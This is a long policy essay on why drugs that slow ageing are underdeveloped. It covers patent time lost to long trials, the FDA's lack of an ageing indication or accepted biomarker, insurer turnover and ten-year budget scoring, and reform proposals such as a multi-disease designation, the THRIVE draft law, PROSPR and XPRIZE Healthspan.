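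*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* reports results that seem to contradict the study by Budish and colleagues. Companies mainly sponsored trials in breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer. Five-year survival in stage III is about 72% for breast cancer, 99% for prostate cancer and 89% for colorectal cancer. These are also among the most common cancers, so companies may choose them for their large markets despite the longer trials. Budish and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients, so their comparison is probably the better guide.

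Later work does support the assumption that more research leads to longer lives. The economist Frank Lichtenberg (2018) found that cancers caused fewer deaths before age 75 when researchers had published more funded studies on them 9 to 15 years earlier. He estimated that research saved 566,000 years of life before age 75 in 2013.

The study can't show how much of the problem comes from patents and how much from impatience. In the slides *What inventions are we missing?*, Williams (2019) warned that the estimates "cannot speak directly to patents". AcaWiki's *Patents and Research Investments*, a summary of a later paper by the same three economists, quotes their view that there is "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on how strongly research responds to patent length. Adding patent years might therefore do less for drugs against ageing than the illustration suggests. The case for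 shortening trials is stronger, because shorter trials would help whether the cause is patents or impatience.

### No approved use and no accepted measurement

Slowing ageing presents the same difficulty as preventing cancer, but to a greater degree. The people who would benefit most may be healthy when they start treatment, and their diseases may be decades away. A company would also face two obstacles that cancer researchers don't.

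The first reason is that ageing is not an approved use for drugs. A regulator approves a drug for a stated purpose, called an indication, such as lowering blood pressure. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, which Congress created to support the FDA's work, reports in *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* (2026) that there is no indication for ageing. The report summarises a meeting of regulators, researchers and companies that May. The legal scholars Tournas and Marchant explain in *The Fountain of Youth Revisited* (2019) that the FDA reviews treatments for diseases and does not regard ageing as one. They quote leading researchers who expect insurers to refuse to pay for an unapproved treatment, which makes companies reluctant to invest.

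Companies can seek approval for a drug against ageing even though ageing isn't a recognised indication. FDA staff at the meeting said they were ready to discuss a specific drug, a defined group of patients and a proposed way to measure the benefit. But the first company to try would have to pay for years of work without knowing what evidence the agency would accept, and its competitors could then follow the same route at less cost.

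The second obstacle is that the FDA accepts no biological marker of ageing as a surrogate endpoint. By contrast, almost all the main heart drugs reached the market because trials showed that they lowered blood pressure or cholesterol, not that they prevented heart attacks. Researchers identified both measures as risk factors in the Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades. Budish and colleagues note that most of the benefit of such work goes to a company's competitors, so an accepted marker of ageing would be a public good.

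The Reagan-Udall Foundation reports that companies at the 2026 meeting also asked how to choose a dose when the results may take years to appear, and how to show that a drug is safe for long-term use. Sandra Kweder, a former FDA official, said that a drug for healthy people would have to be more than "well-tolerated". A cancer patient may accept nausea and some risk of liver damage in return for another year of life, but a healthy 60-year-old probably would not.

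### Starting with one disease

Most companies in the field therefore develop their drugs for a recognised disease and hope to widen their use later. Stealth BioTherapeutics began with the idea that repairing mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, could lengthen healthspan. Its drug elamipretide won approval in September 2025, but for an ultra-rare disease. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's meeting transcript, the company had tested the drug in more than 1,700 people by then, but its study in healthy older adults covered 23 people for a month, with no placebo group.

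Eric Morgen, a co-founder of the drug developer BioAge Labs, told the meeting that companies taking this route capture only a small part of a drug's value. Each new use needs its own trials, and the patent keeps running during them. If a company wins its first approval ten years after filing the patent, then spends six years testing whether the drug prevents several diseases, it will have four protected years left to sell the drug for that larger purpose. Morgen concluded that development is "under-incentivized dramatically relative to the potential", and described draft legislation that would create a more direct route. He isn't neutral, since BioAge would benefit from such a law, but his argument is consistent with the cancer evidence.

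Developing drugs for diseases may still produce some that slow ageing, even if nobody intends it. Nir Barzilai, who directs ageing research at Albert Einstein College of Medicine, scored existing drugs out of 12 on evidence from animals and people. SGLT2 inhibitors, developed for diabetes, scored the full 12, partly because of roughly 40% reductions in deaths. Much of this evidence comes from patients who already had diabetes, heart failure or kidney disease, so it doesn't show what the drugs would do for healthy people.

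Many teams want to work on ageing, but few of the leading ones are testing new drugs. By May 2026, XPRIZE Healthspan, a $101 million competition, had attracted 789 teams, and 65 had applied for the final with early human data. Only about a quarter of the 40 leading teams were testing drugs, and roughly half of those drugs already existed. Others were testing biological treatments, combinations of exercise or diet with another therapy, or supplements. American companies can sell supplements without first proving that they work, so supplements are a tempting alternative to a long trial.

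### TAME and the drug nobody owns

Metformin has been a standard treatment for diabetes for decades. It costs very little, doctors know its side effects well and its patent expired long ago. Barzilai and colleagues designed a trial called TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin) to find out whether it delays the diseases of old age. They planned to give metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for around six years, and record how soon participants died or developed a new condition such as heart disease, cancer or dementia. Each condition is already a recognised disease, so the FDA would not have to recognise ageing as one. The researchers discussed the design with the agency in 2015, but eleven years later the trial has not started.

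No drug company has much to gain by paying for a trial of metformin against ageing, because every other maker of metformin would also profit from a good result. US law offers three years of exclusive rights for a new use of an old drug, but these would be worth little because doctors could keep prescribing other companies' metformin. Budish and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, no profit-seeking firm would run an expensive trial of whether a pattern of exercise prevents heart disease.

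However, profit can't fully explain TAME's delay. Governments and charities don't need a patent, but they haven't provided enough money to start the trial either. They may doubt that metformin works. Live Well News' *Lifestyle cut chronic disease. Metformin did not* (2026) describes a follow-up of 1,173 people two decades after the Diabetes Prevention Program, a large US trial in people at high risk of diabetes. People assigned to diet and exercise had accumulated less chronic illness, while those assigned to metformin had done no better than the placebo group.

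This is discouraging, but it doesn't answer TAME's question. Doctors usually prescribe metformin to people who develop diabetes, so many in the placebo group probably took it later, which would hide some of any benefit. TAME would also enrol older people without selecting them for diabetes risk. Aging-US's *Metformin Emerges as a Promising Candidate* (2026) describes a more hopeful review, which still calls for research into which people metformin might help and how to measure the effect. Even a clear failure would be useful, because researchers could move on to better candidates, but it would give manufacturers nothing to sell.

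### Failed trials

Tournas and Marchant called law and regulation the main barrier to longer healthy life. Several companies avoided that barrier by targeting a specific disease instead of ageing, but their drugs still failed.

In 2006 researchers reported that resveratrol, a compound in red wine, improved the health and survival of mice on a high-calorie diet. Two years later the drug company GSK paid $720 million for Sirtris, which was developing drugs based on similar biology. GSK closed Sirtris's offices in 2013, having brought none of its drugs to market. Tournas and Marchant attribute resveratrol's disappointing results mainly to metabolic differences between rodents and people.

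The company resTORbio tried to strengthen older people's immune systems by partly blocking mTOR, a protein that controls cell growth. Drugs that block it lengthen life in mice, and early human studies had found better responses to flu vaccine and fewer respiratory infections. But in 2019 a trial with about 1,000 people aged 65 and over found no benefit, and about a quarter of each group developed a respiratory illness. Joan Mannick, a co-founder of the company, told the 2026 meeting that the trial's choice of outcome was partly to blame for the result. The trial counted a broad range of symptoms, including some in people with no laboratory-confirmed infection. She may be right, but people who have developed a drug will naturally look for other explanations when it fails.

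Unity Biotechnology developed drugs meant to kill senescent cells, which are damaged cells that stop dividing and can inflame the tissue around them. It tested one by injecting it into arthritic knees, and reported in 2020 that after 12 weeks the drug had relieved pain no better than a placebo. Another of its drugs, for diabetic eye disease, did not meet the main goal of its trial in 2025, and Unity laid off its staff. A different company, BioAge, stopped a trial of an obesity drug in December 2024 after some participants showed signs of liver damage.

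The limited life of patents doesn't explain any of these failures, because the trials were fairly short and the companies had raised the money to run them. Early research isn't always short of money either. Altos Labs, for example, started in 2022 with $3 billion to study how to rejuvenate cells. So for new compounds, weak science is at least as good an explanation as weak incentives.

Even so, relieving knee pain is a poor test of whether a drug slows ageing. Unity chose it partly because a company can measure pain in weeks, so incentives affected which question the trial could answer. The failures are strong evidence against those drugs but only weak evidence against the broader idea.

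The two explanations also reinforce each other. If the illustrative drug costs 0.6 to develop on the same scale, however long the trial lasts, the company needs about a 13% chance of success to break even with a 5-year trial. With a 15-year trial it needs 66%, or 41% with the extra patent years. Society breaks even on the 15-year trial at about 3%. If repeated failures lowered everyone's estimate of the chance of success to 5%, the drug would still be worth developing for society, but no company would develop it, even with the shorter trial.

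## Who gains and who pays when people age more slowly?

Most patients rely on an insurer or a government to pay for their medicines, so a company developing a drug against ageing has to guess what those payers will think it is worth. If the drug were approved, a payer would be spending money to prevent illnesses 10 or 20 years away. In the United States, someone else would probably be paying the patient's bills by then.

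### Members leave before the savings arrive

Americans often change insurer when they change jobs or when their employer picks another plan. At 65 nearly all of them move to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. *Characterizing Enrollee Turnover and Relations to Benefit Design* (Pickett, Ukert and colleagues, 2019) puts the industry's average turnover at about 15% of members a year. One large insurer lost 2.1% of its group members and 3.4% of its individual members each month, or roughly 22% and 34% a year, according to a study described in Becker's Payer Issues' *Unenrolled members more likely to return if long-term health is prioritized*.

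Suppose an insurer can pay $2,000 for a treatment that is certain to prevent a 50-year-old from getting an illness that would cost $10,000. The table shows the present value of that saving at a 3% discount rate, and how much of it the insurer can expect to receive if 15% or 47% of its members leave each year.

| Age at which the illness would have come | Value of the saving today | Insurer's part with 15% turnover | Insurer's part with 47% turnover |
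|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | $9,150 | $5,620 | $1,360 |
| 60 | $7,440 | $1,460 | $13 |
| 70 | $5,540 | Nothing | Nothing |

In every row, the total saving exceeds the treatment's price. An insurer with 15% turnover would pay for the treatment only when the illness is three years away, because it has a 20% chance of still covering the patient after ten years. It gains nothing from preventing an illness at 70, and most of the illnesses that a drug against ageing might postpone come after 65.

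The example is somewhat too pessimistic, because long-standing members are less likely to leave than new ones, and some who leave come back. Slightly more than a third of those who left returned within five years, according to Vital Record's *Large portion of people who leave their insurance plan re-enroll*, a report on the same large insurer.

Insurers also gain members whose previous insurers paid for prevention. If every insurer paid, these gains and losses might roughly cancel out. But each insurer receives healthier newcomers whether or not it pays for prevention, so it does best by letting others pay. *Suboptimal provision of preventive healthcare due to expected enrollee turnover* (Herring, 2010) sets out this free-riding in a simple model. AI companies would have the same difficulty paying for a shared safety test.

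### Does turnover reduce prevention?

The best measurement comes from the marketplaces where Americans without employer or government insurance buy their own. *Commitment, Competition, and Preventive Care Provision* (Li, 2023) found that the average insurer there kept only 53% of its members from one year to the next. The 47% in the table is the share it did not keep.

Insurers that neglect their members may lose more of them, so a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect. Li therefore looked at turnover caused by hiring. When an industry hires more people across the country, more people leave the marketplace for an employer's plan in states with many jobs in that industry, whatever their insurer has done. A one-percentage-point rise in turnover cut insurers' spending on prevention by $5.31 per member and members' use of preventive services by 0.78 percentage points.

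That is a large effect, given that insurers in Li's model of the Utah market spent $106 per member. It can't hold for large changes in turnover, because 20 more points would then reduce the spending to zero. The money also went to inexpensive measures, such as reminding people about vaccines and cancer screening or paying doctors a bonus for providing them. If turnover discourages insurers from spending on these, they seem unlikely to pay for a costly drug voluntarily.

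Some turnover serves no purpose. In *Unhealthy Insurance Markets*, Cebul, Rebitzer and colleagues (2011) estimate that difficulty finding and comparing policies raises turnover by 64% for the average policy. Automatic re-enrolment would keep more people with their insurer, but in Li's simulation, insurers took advantage of these captive members by raising premiums. Some people then dropped their insurance, and average medical spending rose.

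The simulations had better results when every insurer had to spend a minimum amount on prevention. With a minimum of up to $190 per member, premiums and medical costs fell and insurers' profits rose. No insurer would spend this much alone, because its competitors would get much of the benefit.

### The ten-year window

Medicare keeps most of its members until they die, so it ought to plan further ahead. But Congress decides what Medicare may cover, and before voting it asks the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to estimate a bill's cost, usually over ten years.

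Suppose a treatment for today's 65-year-olds would cost Medicare $10 billion this year and save $1 billion a year from the 8th year to the 25th. At a 3% discount rate, the savings are worth about $11.2 billion today, which is more than the treatment costs. But a ten-year budget estimate includes only three of the 18 years of savings, so it shows a net cost of $7 billion. Members of Congress who support a bill to cover the treatment may then have to find $7 billion in new taxes or cuts to other spending.

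The Preventive Health Savings Act would require CBO, if the leaders of the relevant committees asked, to say whether a bill on prevention was likely to save money in the two decades after the usual budget window. CBO could then prepare full projections for those years but wouldn't have to, according to congress.wiki (2025). The U.S. Senate's *S. 3204* (2025) has sponsors from both parties, and the American Medical Association endorsed it in January 2026, according to Lubell's *Extend the federal budget window to boost preventive health* (2026). As of June 2026, the Senate bill had not advanced since its referral to the Budget Committee in November 2025, and the House version had not advanced since July 2025, according to Congress Docket's *Preventive Health Savings Act* (2025).

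Even if it passed, the change would be modest. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) noted that under an earlier version, Congress could not use the longer estimates to enforce its budget rules. Members could cite the later savings but couldn't use them to offset the $7 billion.

A deeper problem with relying on savings is that prevention often raises spending. *How CBO Analyzes Approaches to Improve Health Through Disease Prevention* (Swagel, 2020) cites a review which found that most preventive services improved health but about 80% of them raised total health spending. The payer has to treat many people to prevent illness in a few, and those who live longer need care for something else later. Counting savings over more years would help only the services that eventually save money. But nobody expects a cancer drug to pay for itself, and it seems odd to demand this of prevention. Prevention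 can also be judged by how much health the money buys.

### What slower ageing is worth

To work out who gains and who pays when people age more slowly, economists usually put a price on a year of life. *Substantial Health And Economic Returns From Delayed Aging* (Goldman, Cutler and colleagues, 2013) simulated the health and spending of Americans over 50 until 2060. In its scenario, research slows ageing gradually between 2010 and 2030. By 2030, a person's risk of dying, becoming disabled or developing a chronic disease is 1.25% lower for each year lived beyond 50.

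| Scenario | Life expectancy at 51, in 2030 |
|---|---|
| No change from current trends | 35.8 more years |
| 25% fewer new cases of heart disease | 36.6 |
| 25% fewer new cases of cancer | 36.9 |
| Slower ageing | 38.0 |

Slower ageing adds 2.2 years of life, most of them healthy, which is at least twice the gain from reducing either disease. Goldman and colleagues valued each extra year in good health at $100,000, discounted at 3% a year, and put the total at $7.1 trillion over fifty years.

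The simulation assumes that research on ageing and research on cancer both succeed, so the comparison does not show that ageing research is the better investment. It also leaves out the cost of the research and of any treatment. The $7.1 trillion is therefore closer to the most that society should be willing to pay for such an advance than to a profit.

*All's well that ages well* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) estimated that slowing ageing enough to add one year to US life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and ten years $367 trillion. Per year of life expectancy, that is about 12 times the estimate by Goldman and colleagues. According to a summary in VoxEU, Scott and colleagues used the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. Goldman and colleagues chose a price they considered conservative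 and let the benefits build up over 20 years, which probably explains much of the gap. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity* (Scott, Ashwin and colleagues), a later comparison of several countries, puts the value of one extra year at 4 to 5% of national income annually.

These estimates differ too much to set a budget by, but even the lowest is very large. Almost all of the value is health that people enjoy, which no insurer or finance ministry can collect as money. Customers don't reward insurers for providing it either. Li found that people choosing a plan would pay almost nothing extra for more preventive care.

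### What longer lives cost the treasury

Goldman and colleagues found that slower ageing would cost the treasury money. Medicare would spend less per person, but in 2060 there would be 6.9% more people aged 65 or over than otherwise, and all of them would draw benefits. Federal and state spending on health care and income support would be nearly $420 billion higher that year, in 2010 dollars, with health care making up about 70% of the increase.

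This works out at roughly $57,000 for each of the 7.3 million extra older people, less than the study's value of $100,000 for a healthy year. So society would probably gain even though the treasury would lose money. Pensions also move money from taxpayers to pensioners, so that part of the cost isn't a loss to society.

In the simulation, gradually raising the eligibility age from 65 to 68 for Medicare and from 67 to 68 for a full Social Security pension would more than cover the extra cost. Goldman and colleagues argue that people who stay healthy longer might accept this more readily. That depends on who gets the treatment, because if poorer people couldn't afford it, they would wait longer for a pension without living any longer.

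Pension costs also complicate the campaign for a longer budget window. CBO counts the benefits that people draw because they live longer. For an anti-ageing drug, these would grow in the second and third decades, so a 30-year estimate might make the drug look worse than a ten-year one unless Congress also raised pension ages.

### Weight-loss drugs as a test

GLP-1 drugs such as Wegovy are a test of whether payers will fund prevention on a large scale. Doctors first used them to treat diabetes, but the drugs also cause substantial weight loss and reduce the risk of heart disease in some patients. Regulators have already approved them, so the science is no longer the main obstacle.

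Since 2003 the law has barred Medicare from covering drugs for weight loss. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in 2024 that lifting the ban would add $38 billion to drug spending by 2034 and save $3 billion on other care, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Estimates Medicare Coverage of Weight-Loss Drugs*. For each user, the government would spend about $4,300 and save about $650 in 2034 (BenefitsPRO, 2024). CBO expected the gap to narrow as drug prices fell and health improved, but thought in 2044 the drugs would probably still cost more than they saved.

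Researchers at the USC Schaeffer Center object that the Congressional Budget Office assumed most patients would stop treatment too soon to benefit. Of 300,000 people starting treatment in 2026, only 71,000 would still be on it three years later. If more people stayed on treatment, savings per user would rise, but so would drug spending.

The price has since dropped. KFF's *What to Know About the BALANCE Model for GLP-1s* (2026) explains that the manufacturers agreed to charge Medicare $245 a month, of which the patient pays $50. The government therefore pays about $2,340 a year per patient, a little over half of CBO's figure for 2034 but still more than three times the expected saving.

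Most Medicare members get their medicines through private insurers' drug plans. The government invited these plans to cover the drugs from 2027 and offered to absorb some of their losses, provided that plans which together had 80% of members took part. If only a few plans had joined, they might have attracted most of the people who wanted an expensive drug. UnitedHealth and CVS declined (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2026), and in April 2026 the government postponed the scheme indefinitely. A Medicare official quoted by Fierce Healthcare said that insurers worried about instability in the drug-plan market and did not know how many people would use the drugs.

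The insurers' refusal fits the turnover argument but doesn't prove it, since uncertainty about costs would have been reason enough. Some insurers also had a more basic reason to refuse, because their plans covered only medicines. Such a plan pays for the drug, but Medicare saves the money if the patient avoids a heart attack.

Medicare now pays directly for GLP-1 drugs for weight loss, in a temporary programme that runs from July 2026 to the end of 2027 and leaves insurers with no risk. Nearly 4 million people could qualify (Olsen, 2026, *Nearly 4M Medicare beneficiaries could access GLP-1s for weight loss*). The administration used its existing powers to run experiments, so Congress didn't have to pass a bill costing $35 billion. This shows that a determined government can get around the ten-year window. But many people need to take these drugs for years, and KFF sees no clear path to coverage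 after 2027.

US states can choose whether to cover weight-loss drugs under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. The number that do so fell from 16 in 2025 to 13 in January 2026. KFF attributes the fall to the drugs' cost, tight state budgets and federal cuts.

### Would one payer for life do better?

Li's simulations of the Utah marketplace suggest that a single insurer would spend more on prevention than two would, at least on inexpensive care. In the simulations, having one insurer instead of two roughly tripled spending on prevention, to more than $300 per member, and cut medical costs by 2.7 to 6.5%. The single insurer could also charge more, so premiums ranged from 2.9% lower to 26.5% higher, depending on the assumptions. It would still lose its members to Medicare at 65.

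England's National Health Service (NHS) comes closer to being a lifelong payer. It covers residents from birth to death and is funded by taxes, so it has no premiums to raise. In December 2024, its advisory body on the value of treatments recommended the weight-loss drug tirzepatide for a group of about 3.4 million people. The NHS judged that it didn't have the money or staff to treat them all at once, and planned to reach about 220,000 in the first three years, starting with those in greatest medical need.

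A lifelong payer therefore judged the drug worth its price, but still had to pay for it out of the current budget. Other parts of government, not the NHS, also receive the taxes that healthier people pay and bear the cost of their pensions. One expensive drug is a narrow basis for comparing countries, and the NHS might do better than American insurers on vaccines or screening, which cost much less in the first year.

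## What would make drugs against ageing worth developing?

Even a payer that plans for a lifetime can buy only the drugs that companies have developed. To get more drugs developed, reformers want to let trials finish sooner, make the route to approval easier, or provide funding before or after the research.

The table applies some of these changes to the earlier example of a drug that needs a 15-year trial, costs $60 million to develop and has sales of $100 million a year under patent.

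| Change | Value to the company today if the drug works | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $147 million | 41% |
| A bonus of $100 million on approval | $171 million | 35% |
| Five more years of exclusive sales | $182 million | 33% |
| Approval three years sooner | $226 million | 27% |
| Provisional sales from year 5, at half the normal level until year 15 | $282 million | 21% |
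| An early measurement that cuts the trial to 5 years | $472 million | 13% |

The extra years of exclusive sales add little because the company would wait 25 years for the first of them. A shorter trial is worth much more, but it is also the change most likely to let a useless or harmful drug through.

### What should a trial measure?

Researchers disagreed about this at the May 2026 meeting on drugs against ageing, according to the transcript of the morning session, the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Regulatory Constructs for Gerotherapeutic Drug, Biologic & Device* (2026).

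John Beard of Columbia University argued for intrinsic capacity, a measure of what a person's body and mind can do. It covers movement, thinking, mood, the senses and vitality, meaning the physical reserves that support the others. Beard objected that disease, disability and death come late, so a trial must run for years before enough of them occur. Intrinsic capacity declines gradually from about age 50. In several large population studies, people with low scores were more likely to die or need care, after adjusting for age, sex, social position and existing diseases.

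Stephen Kritchevsky of Wake Forest University prefers to count health problems. A frailty index lists many age-related problems, and a person's score is the share they have. Nobody can predict which diseases a particular person will get, but the score rises whichever they are. Kritchevsky's example was Look AHEAD, a trial of diet, exercise and weight loss in more than 5,000 people with type 2 diabetes. The programme lasted about nine years. Almost 20 years after it began, its participants still had lower frailty scores than the comparison group, by roughly the amount that one year of ageing adds.

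But Look AHEAD was designed mainly to test whether the programme prevented heart attacks, strokes and deaths from them, and the researchers stopped the trial early, in 2012, because it did not. A drug with the same results would have slowed ageing on one measure and failed on another. Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health had similar doubts about the TAME trial of metformin, which would count any new age-related disease as an outcome. They worried that the most common disease would largely determine the result, and that a benefit might have nothing to do with ageing. One reviewer wanted a separate trial for each disease, which would defeat the purpose of studying the diseases together.

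David Allison of Baylor College of Medicine distrusts every index of this kind. Scientists have no agreed definition of ageing to test an index against, and Allison said that, given enough computing time, he could find a plausible alternative that gave a different answer. He compared researchers who report better biomarkers to a coast guard that boasts of faster boats without counting the people it has rescued. Allison would count deaths instead. Nobody can follow 20-year-olds until they die of old age, but a trial could compare death rates over about five years in people who start at many different ages. When Allison and colleagues reanalysed past rat and mouse studies as if they had ended at two years, they almost always got the same answer as from full lifespans, though they needed about five times as many animals.

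Such a trial must be very large because few participants die while it runs. By the standard formula, a trial with two equal groups needs about 1,200 events, such as deaths, for an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cuts the event rate by 15%. If 10% of the placebo group would die within five years, the trial must enrol about 13,000 people. If it instead counted new diseases, and 40% of the placebo group would develop one in that time, about 3,200 people would be enough, which is close to TAME's planned size.

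Intrinsic capacity could make trials smaller still, because everyone has a score and it can change within months. Its weakness is that its parts are only weakly correlated. If ageing were a single process, people who moved poorly for their age should also tend to have poor memory and eyesight for their age. *Intrinsic Capacity Framework for Geroscience and Healthspan Trials* (2026), a statement by 27 experts convened by the US health research funding agency ARPA-H, reports that such correlations never exceeded about 0.28 in an analysis of UK Biobank, a large British health study, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A single total could therefore hide the harm if a drug strengthened the legs but worsened memory.

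Beard, Kritchevsky and Allison were all in that group, so its conclusions are a fair guide to what the rival camps can accept. For now, the group recommends testing one part of intrinsic capacity at a time, such as walking speed, in older people who have begun to decline but still live independently. It does not regard intrinsic capacity as a proven stand-in for death or disability, and does not want a single total score to be the usual main outcome of a trial.

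This advice fits the FDA's position. Justin Penzenstadler, an official at the agency, told the meeting that measures of how people feel, function or survive need much less validation than other measures, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation. Walking faster is a benefit in itself, so a company would not have to prove that it predicts anything else. But ARPA-H's experts warn that fit people in their sixties already score near the top of the usual tests, which leaves little room for a drug to improve their scores. Measures of function are therefore much more useful for drugs that restore lost strength than for drugs meant to keep a healthy 60-year-old healthy.

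### Measurements that misled

A preventive drug would need a valid surrogate endpoint, a measurement that reliably predicts whether the drug benefits patients, and plausible ones have proved wrong before. People who have irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. In 1991 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial reported that 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by about 72% and lowered the harmful kind by about 25%. The company abandoned it in 2006, after a trial of some 15,000 people in which 93 died on the drug and 59 without it.

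A score can predict death without causing it, as grey hair does, so a drug that improves the score may change nothing else. A drug can also do harm that the score doesn't capture. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, which may explain some of the deaths. No population study, however large, can reveal either problem. Researchers have to change the score with a treatment, preferably several unrelated ones, and see what happens to the patients. ARPA-H's experts set this as a goal for the next three to seven years. David Furman of the Buck Institute, which studies ageing, said "we don't have the data yet" when asked whether acting early on a falling score helps people live longer (Oman Observer's *What is intrinsic capacity*).

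Even a good marker may be reliable only for some drugs. At the 2026 meeting, FDA staff and former regulators cited bone density in osteoporosis as an example of how a marker can become accepted. Yet in a 1990 trial, fluoride made women's spines about 35% denser without significantly reducing spinal fractures, and fractures elsewhere became more common. A marker of ageing that was reliable for metformin might likewise be unreliable for a drug that acts differently.

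### Better coordination at the FDA

The FDA has separate divisions for heart disease, cancer, brain disease and so on. A company that wants to show that one drug prevents heart attacks, diabetes and dementia must deal with three divisions, which may want different evidence. *The Multi-Disease Therapeutic Designation* (June 2026), by the advocacy group Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, proposes a special status for such drugs. To qualify, a drug would have to act on a mechanism shared by at least two serious diseases of ageing, and early human evidence would have to suggest that it could help. The FDA would then form a single review team, advise the company from the first human trials and review the application in parts as the company finished them.

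The standard for approval would stay the same, and the company would receive no money. The change would mainly require FDA staff time. The Alliance estimates that seeking approval for several diseases adds three to five years to development. It is campaigning for the change, so its estimate may be too high, but even three years would matter in the illustration.

Better coordination might also prevent a poor choice of outcome measure, like the one Joan Mannick partly blamed for the failed mTOR trial. She told the Reagan-Udall Foundation's meeting that the FDA had asked her team to count only laboratory-confirmed infections in the mid-sized trial. The agency dropped that condition for the final trial because few people get tested in ordinary life. A single review team might have made the same choice, since the agency said at the time that it was learning too, but perhaps early enough for the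 company to test the measure first.

The Breakthrough Therapy designation, which Congress created in 2012, is a good precedent. It also offers intensive advice and no money. By the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives' count, 374 products with this status had reached approval by March 2026. That count is weak evidence that the designation helps, because the FDA chooses drugs that already look promising. But *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Amitabh Chandra, Jennifer Kao, Kathleen Miller and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the programme shortened late-stage development by 23%, with no sign that the drugs were less safe.

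In July the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives narrowed its request. *The Multi-Disease Prevention Designation* (2026) proposes a designation that covers only claims of prevention, rules out a general approval for "healthspan" and ties each drug's label to named diseases. A typical trial would last five to seven years and enrol older people who already have several diseases, so the designation would do little for drugs aimed at healthy people. The Alliance also expects validated scores of intrinsic capacity to replace trials that would take decades, although ARPA-H's experts have not endorsed that use.

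Neither version had become a bill by July 2026, when the Alliance was still calling for someone to draft the text. Congress must pass a law by the end of September 2027 to renew the fees drug companies pay to the FDA, and the Alliance hopes to attach the designation to it. A separate draft House bill would speed up the validation of biomarkers and outcome measures in general, according to the Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss (2026).

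### Earlier sales and longer protection

The draft THRIVE Act would go much further and let companies sell a drug before they had fully proved that it worked. Two advocacy groups, the Healthspan Action Coalition (2025) and the Kitalys Institute, published it in March 2025. A product could go on sale with early clinical evidence that it was likely to lengthen healthspan. The company would have seven years to produce stronger evidence, and would lose its approval after 14 years if it still lacked the proof that the FDA normally requires. Exclusive rights would grow at each stage, and breakthroughs would earn cash prizes. The time limits may have changed since. Eric Morgen of BioAge told the Reagan-Udall Foundation's meeting in May 2026 that companies would have five years for each step.

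THRIVE directly addresses the problem of patents running out during long trials, because a company would earn income while its trial was still running. Patients would bear the risk, and many would pay for drugs that turned out to do nothing. The company might also struggle to finish its trial, since few people would accept a possible placebo when they could buy the drug.

Even with a deadline for further evidence, withdrawing a drug can be hard. In 2011 the FDA gave early approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Supporters of early approval can cite the company Loyal, which is seeking conditional approval from the FDA's veterinary centre for a drug to lengthen dogs' lives. But dogs age quickly enough for the full evidence to arrive within a few years, and it would take longer in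 people.

*The Advanced Approval Pathway for Longevity Medicines* (AAPLM), an older plan published by the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives in 2023, combined coordination with rewards that companies could count on. It would give a company up to five more years of patent protection each time it won approval for another disease. The company would also receive a priority review voucher, which gets some other drug reviewed by the FDA in about six months instead of ten. It could sell the voucher, and earlier ones from a programme for rare childhood diseases had sold for between $67 million and $350 million.

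The Alliance says that AAPLM would cost taxpayers almost nothing. That seems wrong for the patent extensions, because Medicare and other payers would pay high prices for longer. Vouchers also take up FDA reviewers' time, since they must rush the review of a drug that may not be urgent. And the FDA would have to decide which drugs deserved the rewards. One suggested criterion is whether the company's mission statement focuses on ageing, but any company could easily change its mission statement to meet it.

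Longer patents may also be a weaker incentive than they used to be. Since 2022, US law has allowed Medicare to negotiate the price of many drugs 9 to 13 years after their first approval. If a company started with one common disease and spent the next nine years proving that its drug prevented several others, the negotiated price could take effect just as the larger market opened.

Both plans remain proposals. The Healthspan Action Coalition's *Our Policy Work* describes THRIVE as legislation the group is developing for introduction in Congress. AAPLM's supporters are using Action Network's *Drive Aging Research Gains by Supporting the Implementation of NIHLAR & AAPLM* to ask people to write to their representatives.

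### Paying for the research or for the result

Push funding pays for research in advance, while pull funding pays only for a result. PROSPR, a programme run by ARPA-H, is mostly push funding. It offers up to $144 million over five years to seven teams. Their contracts depend on research milestones, so the agency can stop paying a team that falls behind. The programme aims to shorten trials of drugs against ageing from decades to between one and three years.

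The largest known share, up to $34.5 million, goes to a team led by Stanford University. According to the Buck Institute's *THRIVE* (the team's name, unrelated to the draft law), the team will build an intrinsic capacity score that predicts death, disease, hospital stays and loss of function up to 20 years ahead, and a home test costing under $100. Because the team can't wait 20 years to check its predictions, it will build the score from existing long-term studies, then test whether a healthier way of life improves it. An improvement would show that the score responds to treatment, but not that people whose scores improved went on to live longer. A team at Columbia University will look for evidence of this by combining data from earlier trials whose treatments improved people's health.

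PROSPR also pays for work that companies have little reason to do. A team in San Antonio will test whether three approved drugs work against ageing: rapamycin, semaglutide and an SGLT2 inhibitor. Rapamycin's original patents expired years ago, so it has the same commercial problem as metformin. The Reagan-Udall Foundation reports that by July 2026 the Stanford team had begun submitting its measure to the FDA, while two of the teams with newer compounds were still doing preclinical work.

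XPRIZE Healthspan is mostly pull funding, which pays for results. The prize goes to a treatment that restores muscle, mental and immune function by at least ten years, and ideally 20, in people aged 50 to 90 after no more than a year of treatment (XPRIZE's *20 Healthspan Finalist Teams Advance in the Race to Extend Healthy Aging*). A prize paid only at the end would exclude teams that couldn't afford a trial, so XPRIZE has given out part of the money along the way. Forty teams received $250,000 each in 2025, and ten of the 20 finalists received $1 million each in August 2026. The finalists will run trials of up to a year between 2026 and 2029, and XPRIZE will award up to $81 million in 2030.

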